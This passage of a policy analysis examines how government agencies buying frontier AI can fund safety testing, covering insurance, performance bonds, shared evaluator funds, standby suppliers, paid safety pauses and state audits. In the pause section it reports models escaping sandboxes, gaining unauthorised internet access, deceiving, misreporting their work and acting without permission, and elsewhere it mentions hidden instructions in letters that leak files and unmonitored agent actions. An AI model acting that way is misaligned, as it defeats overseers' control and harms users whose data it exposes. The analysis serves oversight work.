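Compulsory insurance rewards prevention only if the insurer charges less for a safer system. Brundage and colleagues would let a supplier use either a special AI policy or a general one that explicitly covers AI. This requirement would deal with the uncertainty created by recent AI exclusions, at least for companies that sell to governments. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to operational risks in the use of AI than to the much less predictable risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might be able to price an operational risk such as a leak of claimants' files.

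In the earlier example, safety work costing $4 million a year reduces the chance of a $100 million incident from 10% to 2%. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, a policy that pays $50 million after such an incident should cost $5 million a year without the work and $1 million with it. The $4 million saving just covers the cost of the work. If the insurer can't tell a supplier that does the work from one that doesn't, and charges both $3 million, doing the work doesn't lower a supplier's premium.

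The insurer therefore needs good test results. If it gets them only from the supplier, it has much the same problem as the agency. An agency that pays for independent tests could share the results with the insurer, which would give the supplier a financial reason to care about them. But so far there is little public evidence that insurers' prices accurately reflect how safe a frontier model is.

Under a performance bond, a third party called a surety promises to pay the agency or arrange for the work if the supplier fails to perform, and then recovers its loss from the supplier. Because the supplier still bears the loss in the end, a bond preserves more of the supplier's incentive to perform than insurance does. US law has required performance bonds for most substantial federal construction contracts since 1935, but the FAR has generally discouraged them for other work.

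Bonds would be difficult to use for AI because the surety pays only if the supplier has broken a duty in the contract, and it is harder to prove that red-teaming was inadequate than that a builder has abandoned a bridge. A surety would probably dispute a claim that 80 hours of red-teaming weren't imaginative enough. Bonds are more practical for definite obligations, such as delivering the data export, keeping the old model running for 30 days or paying for a failed test round. Large bonds would also favour the biggest developers, since a surety will hesitate to back a small company that couldn't repay it.

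### An evaluator paid from a common fund

Under the specimen testing duty, the agency appoints and pays the company that does the specialist red-teaming. Many agencies would struggle to find such a company or judge its work. They could instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay an evaluator for each supplier.

The main purpose is to prevent a supplier from rewarding a lenient examiner with more business. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can decline into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They mention other sources of money, such as an industry levy, a regulator-run pool and payments by insurers. They say the evidence is limited and the best model for frontier AI is unclear, and they call for more research.

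The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution.

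The researchers changed all these things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Red-teaming is also harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. But a fund could easily assign evaluators the same way and have a second company repeat the scripted tests.

A common fund could also save money. Suppose 40 agencies use the same model, which changes six times a year, and each pays $80,000 for specialist attacks on every version. Together they spend $19.2 million a year. If 60% of that work is identical for every agency, the fund can pay for the shared part once per version, for $288,000 a year. The agencies then spend another $7.7 million on attacks specific to their own systems, and the total falls to about $8 million. The saving would be much smaller if the agencies used different models or wrote very different standing instructions.

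GSA already charges a 0.75% fee on sales under its schedules to pay for running them, and it could collect money for testing the same way. A second 0.75% fee on $1.5 billion of sales, the amount implied by Anthropic's estimate of its federal discount, would raise about $11 million. That is slightly more than CAISI's yearly budget, although nobody knows how long the government would take to spend the $1.5 billion. GSA would probably need new legal authority to use such a fee for testing. The fee should be compulsory, because agencies that didn't pay would still benefit from the shared tests.

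A fund doesn't make evaluators completely independent, because they still need developers to give them access to future models. Brundage and colleagues say this can create pressure to soften findings. A contract can reduce that pressure by requiring the developer to give access to whichever evaluator the fund appoints. A government-run fund could also come under political pressure, as critics fear with CAISSI.

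There may not be enough evaluators either. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI safety. METR, a US non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If every agency suddenly required a thorough evaluation, evaluators would have to rush many of them.

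### A second supplier kept ready

An agency can reject an unsafe model more easily if another supplier has already connected and tested a replacement. It can also send more work to whichever supplier does better in the safety tests. If the benefits office pays by the letter, shifting 10% of its letters to that supplier also shifts about $2 million in yearly revenue, a substantial reward that requires no extra fee.

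A second supplier can win the government better terms, but developing one can be expensive. In 1984 the US Air Force began dividing its orders for fighter engines between Pratt & Whitney, previously the only supplier, and General Electric. The competition brought the Air Force better warranties. But in 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for the F-35 fighter because it expected to spend nearly $3 billion more before the engine was ready to compete, and doubted that the savings would justify the expense.

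Using the invented figures, the benefits office would pay $6 million to connect a second model to the case files and $2 million to test it. Keeping the model available and testing each new version would cost, say, another $1.5 million a year, bringing the total over three years to $12.5 million.

Most of the benefit comes from a lower switching cost. The office would already have paid for the connections and the first tests, so the cost of switching would fall from $15 million to $7 million. If the first supplier's later prices are not already fixed, it can demand up to $8 million less. Suppose the standby model also cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million incident from 2% to 1%, because the office can stop using a faulty version immediately. That reduction is worth another $3 million over three years. The total benefit is then at most $11 million, which is $1.5 million less than the cost.

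A second supplier therefore looks like poor value for this office, especially if it has already fixed its option prices. Sharing the arrangement could change that. If a similar office paid half of the $8 million for connections and first tests, the cost to each would fall to $8.5 million. A military unit that can't do the work by hand might reasonably pay the full amount.

The standby model has to be usable when the office needs it. Sending it perhaps 5% of the letters would keep its connections working and give staff practice. The supplier should also have to test each new version before it becomes the standby. Even so, the two models can share a weakness, so a hidden instruction that works on one may work on the other.

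An agency should also be prepared to lose its second supplier. NASA was too reluctant to lose Boeing's Starliner, and the benefits office could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it guarantees the standby supplier 5% of its letters regardless of test results.

### Payment during a safety pause

Developers can decide to withhold a model while their government contracts are running, and OpenAI did something like this repeatedly in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

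OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it ended on 1 October after 11 days.

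During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. In alignment tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

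OpenAI's new federal pricing deal began on 1 October. None of these accounts reports that customers lost a model they were already using, and the published terms promise a discount but no particular successor model. But if an agency had ordered a system built on GPT-6.1 Astra, its supplier would have been late.

The usual US rules protect a contractor when the government orders work to stop. Under the FAR's stop-work clause, 52.242-15, a contracting officer can halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The officer must then cancel the order or terminate the work. If work resumes, the contractor can claim a higher price and more time to make up for the stoppage. The clause doesn't cover a contractor that stops on its own initiative, and it isn't part of the standard commercial terms. Those terms excuse a failure to perform only if the cause was beyond the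 contractor's control and not its fault. A developer that withholds its own model would have trouble meeting that condition.

A penalty for lateness can push a supplier to release a model it distrusts. Suppose the supplier must deliver a new version by 1 October or pay $20,000 for each late day. In September it finds a fault, and repairing it would delay delivery by 60 days and cost $1.2 million in penalties. If it releases the model without the repair, there is a 5% chance of a $100 million incident, for which it would owe $6 million. Its expected liability is $300,000, so the penalty makes release cheaper than waiting.

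The agency's expected share of that loss is 5% of $94 million, or $4.7 million, so the agency would do better to give up the $1.2 million penalty and keep using the old version, as long as that version is reasonably safe. It should keep paying the normal price for the old version and pay nothing for the new one until it arrives. It should not pay a bonus for pausing, because that would reward the supplier for producing a faulty model.

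Withdrawing a model already in service is more expensive. The benefits office pays about $55,000 a day for the service, and if payment stops as soon as the model is withdrawn, the supplier has a strong reason to keep a doubtful model running. The contract could continue half the payment for up to 30 days, which would cost about $820,000. Reading the letters by hand would cost another $600,000, bringing the total to $1.4 million. This would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the $100 million incident by at least 1.4 percentage points.

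A late supplier could describe an ordinary delay as a safety pause. To prevent this, the contract could require the supplier to show an independent evaluator the failed test within five days, and protect the supplier only if the evaluator agrees that the fault is serious. The supplier should also have to withhold the model from other customers exposed to the same fault. Protection could end after 60 days in any year, and the agency could then leave without penalty. A 13-month delay like Boeing's would exceed that limit even if the supplier called it a safety pause.

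Some officials will dislike any clause that helps a supplier withhold its model. GSA's March draft instead prohibited refusals based on the supplier's own policies, and EFF called such limits on a company's safeguards "misguided, at best". A military buyer has better reasons to worry, since a sudden pause could endanger an operation. Its contract could let the supplier withhold new versions but require notice, or a tested replacement, before the supplier withdraws a version already in use.

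OpenAI paused and shelved its model without any known payment from a customer. That suggests a large developer under heavy public scrutiny may not need a paid pause, at least when the fault is serious and the old product still sells. A small integrator that depends on one government delivery date is more likely to need one.

### Relying on audits that someone else requires

Agencies may hope to save money by using audits that developers must undergo anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require yearly independent audits from 2028. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have similar laws but don't require these audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to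 Regulate Frontier AI*.

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act bars either company from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has some reason to please the developer.

The audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act, including its requirement to publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An auditor could therefore correctly find full compliance without ever testing for the benefits office's problem, which is whether a claimant's letter can make the model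 disclose another person's file.

An agency won't automatically see the whole audit report. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, and even the state authorities receive a redacted version. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. An agency that relied on a poor audit would need a right in its own contract to recover anything.

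The timing is also awkward, because if the three-year purchase starts in January 2027, the office will have no audit during the base year. The first report might arrive in time for its decision on the third year. An annual audit can also go out of date quickly when the model changes six times a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the audits' late start as useful because it leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

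Voluntary arrangements may give evaluators better access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. US regulators already place staff inside important banks and nuclear plants. But a public pledge gives an agency no right to see the findings, and the developer can withdraw the pledge unless a contract or law makes it binding.

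A pilot review at OpenAI shows why inside access is valuable. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. One could have let AI agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs. An agency that wants to rely on such a review should ask for a follow-up test.

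Dean Ball (2025) has proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An agency could use the certificate as evidence when it compares bids. A fee or a larger share of the work comes from the buyer, but this protection would come partly at the expense of people harmed by the misuse, who would lose a possible claim. Brundage and colleagues warn against granting broad protection in exchange for shallow audits.

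An agency can still save some money by reusing a good audit. Suppose the benefits office would otherwise pay $300,000 for a review of the developer's security, internal controls and incident procedures. It could ask in its contract for the unredacted audit report, or for permission for its testing company to read the report at the developer's premises, and then review only what the auditor left out. It would still need to spend the $480,000 a year on specialist attacks against its own configuration.
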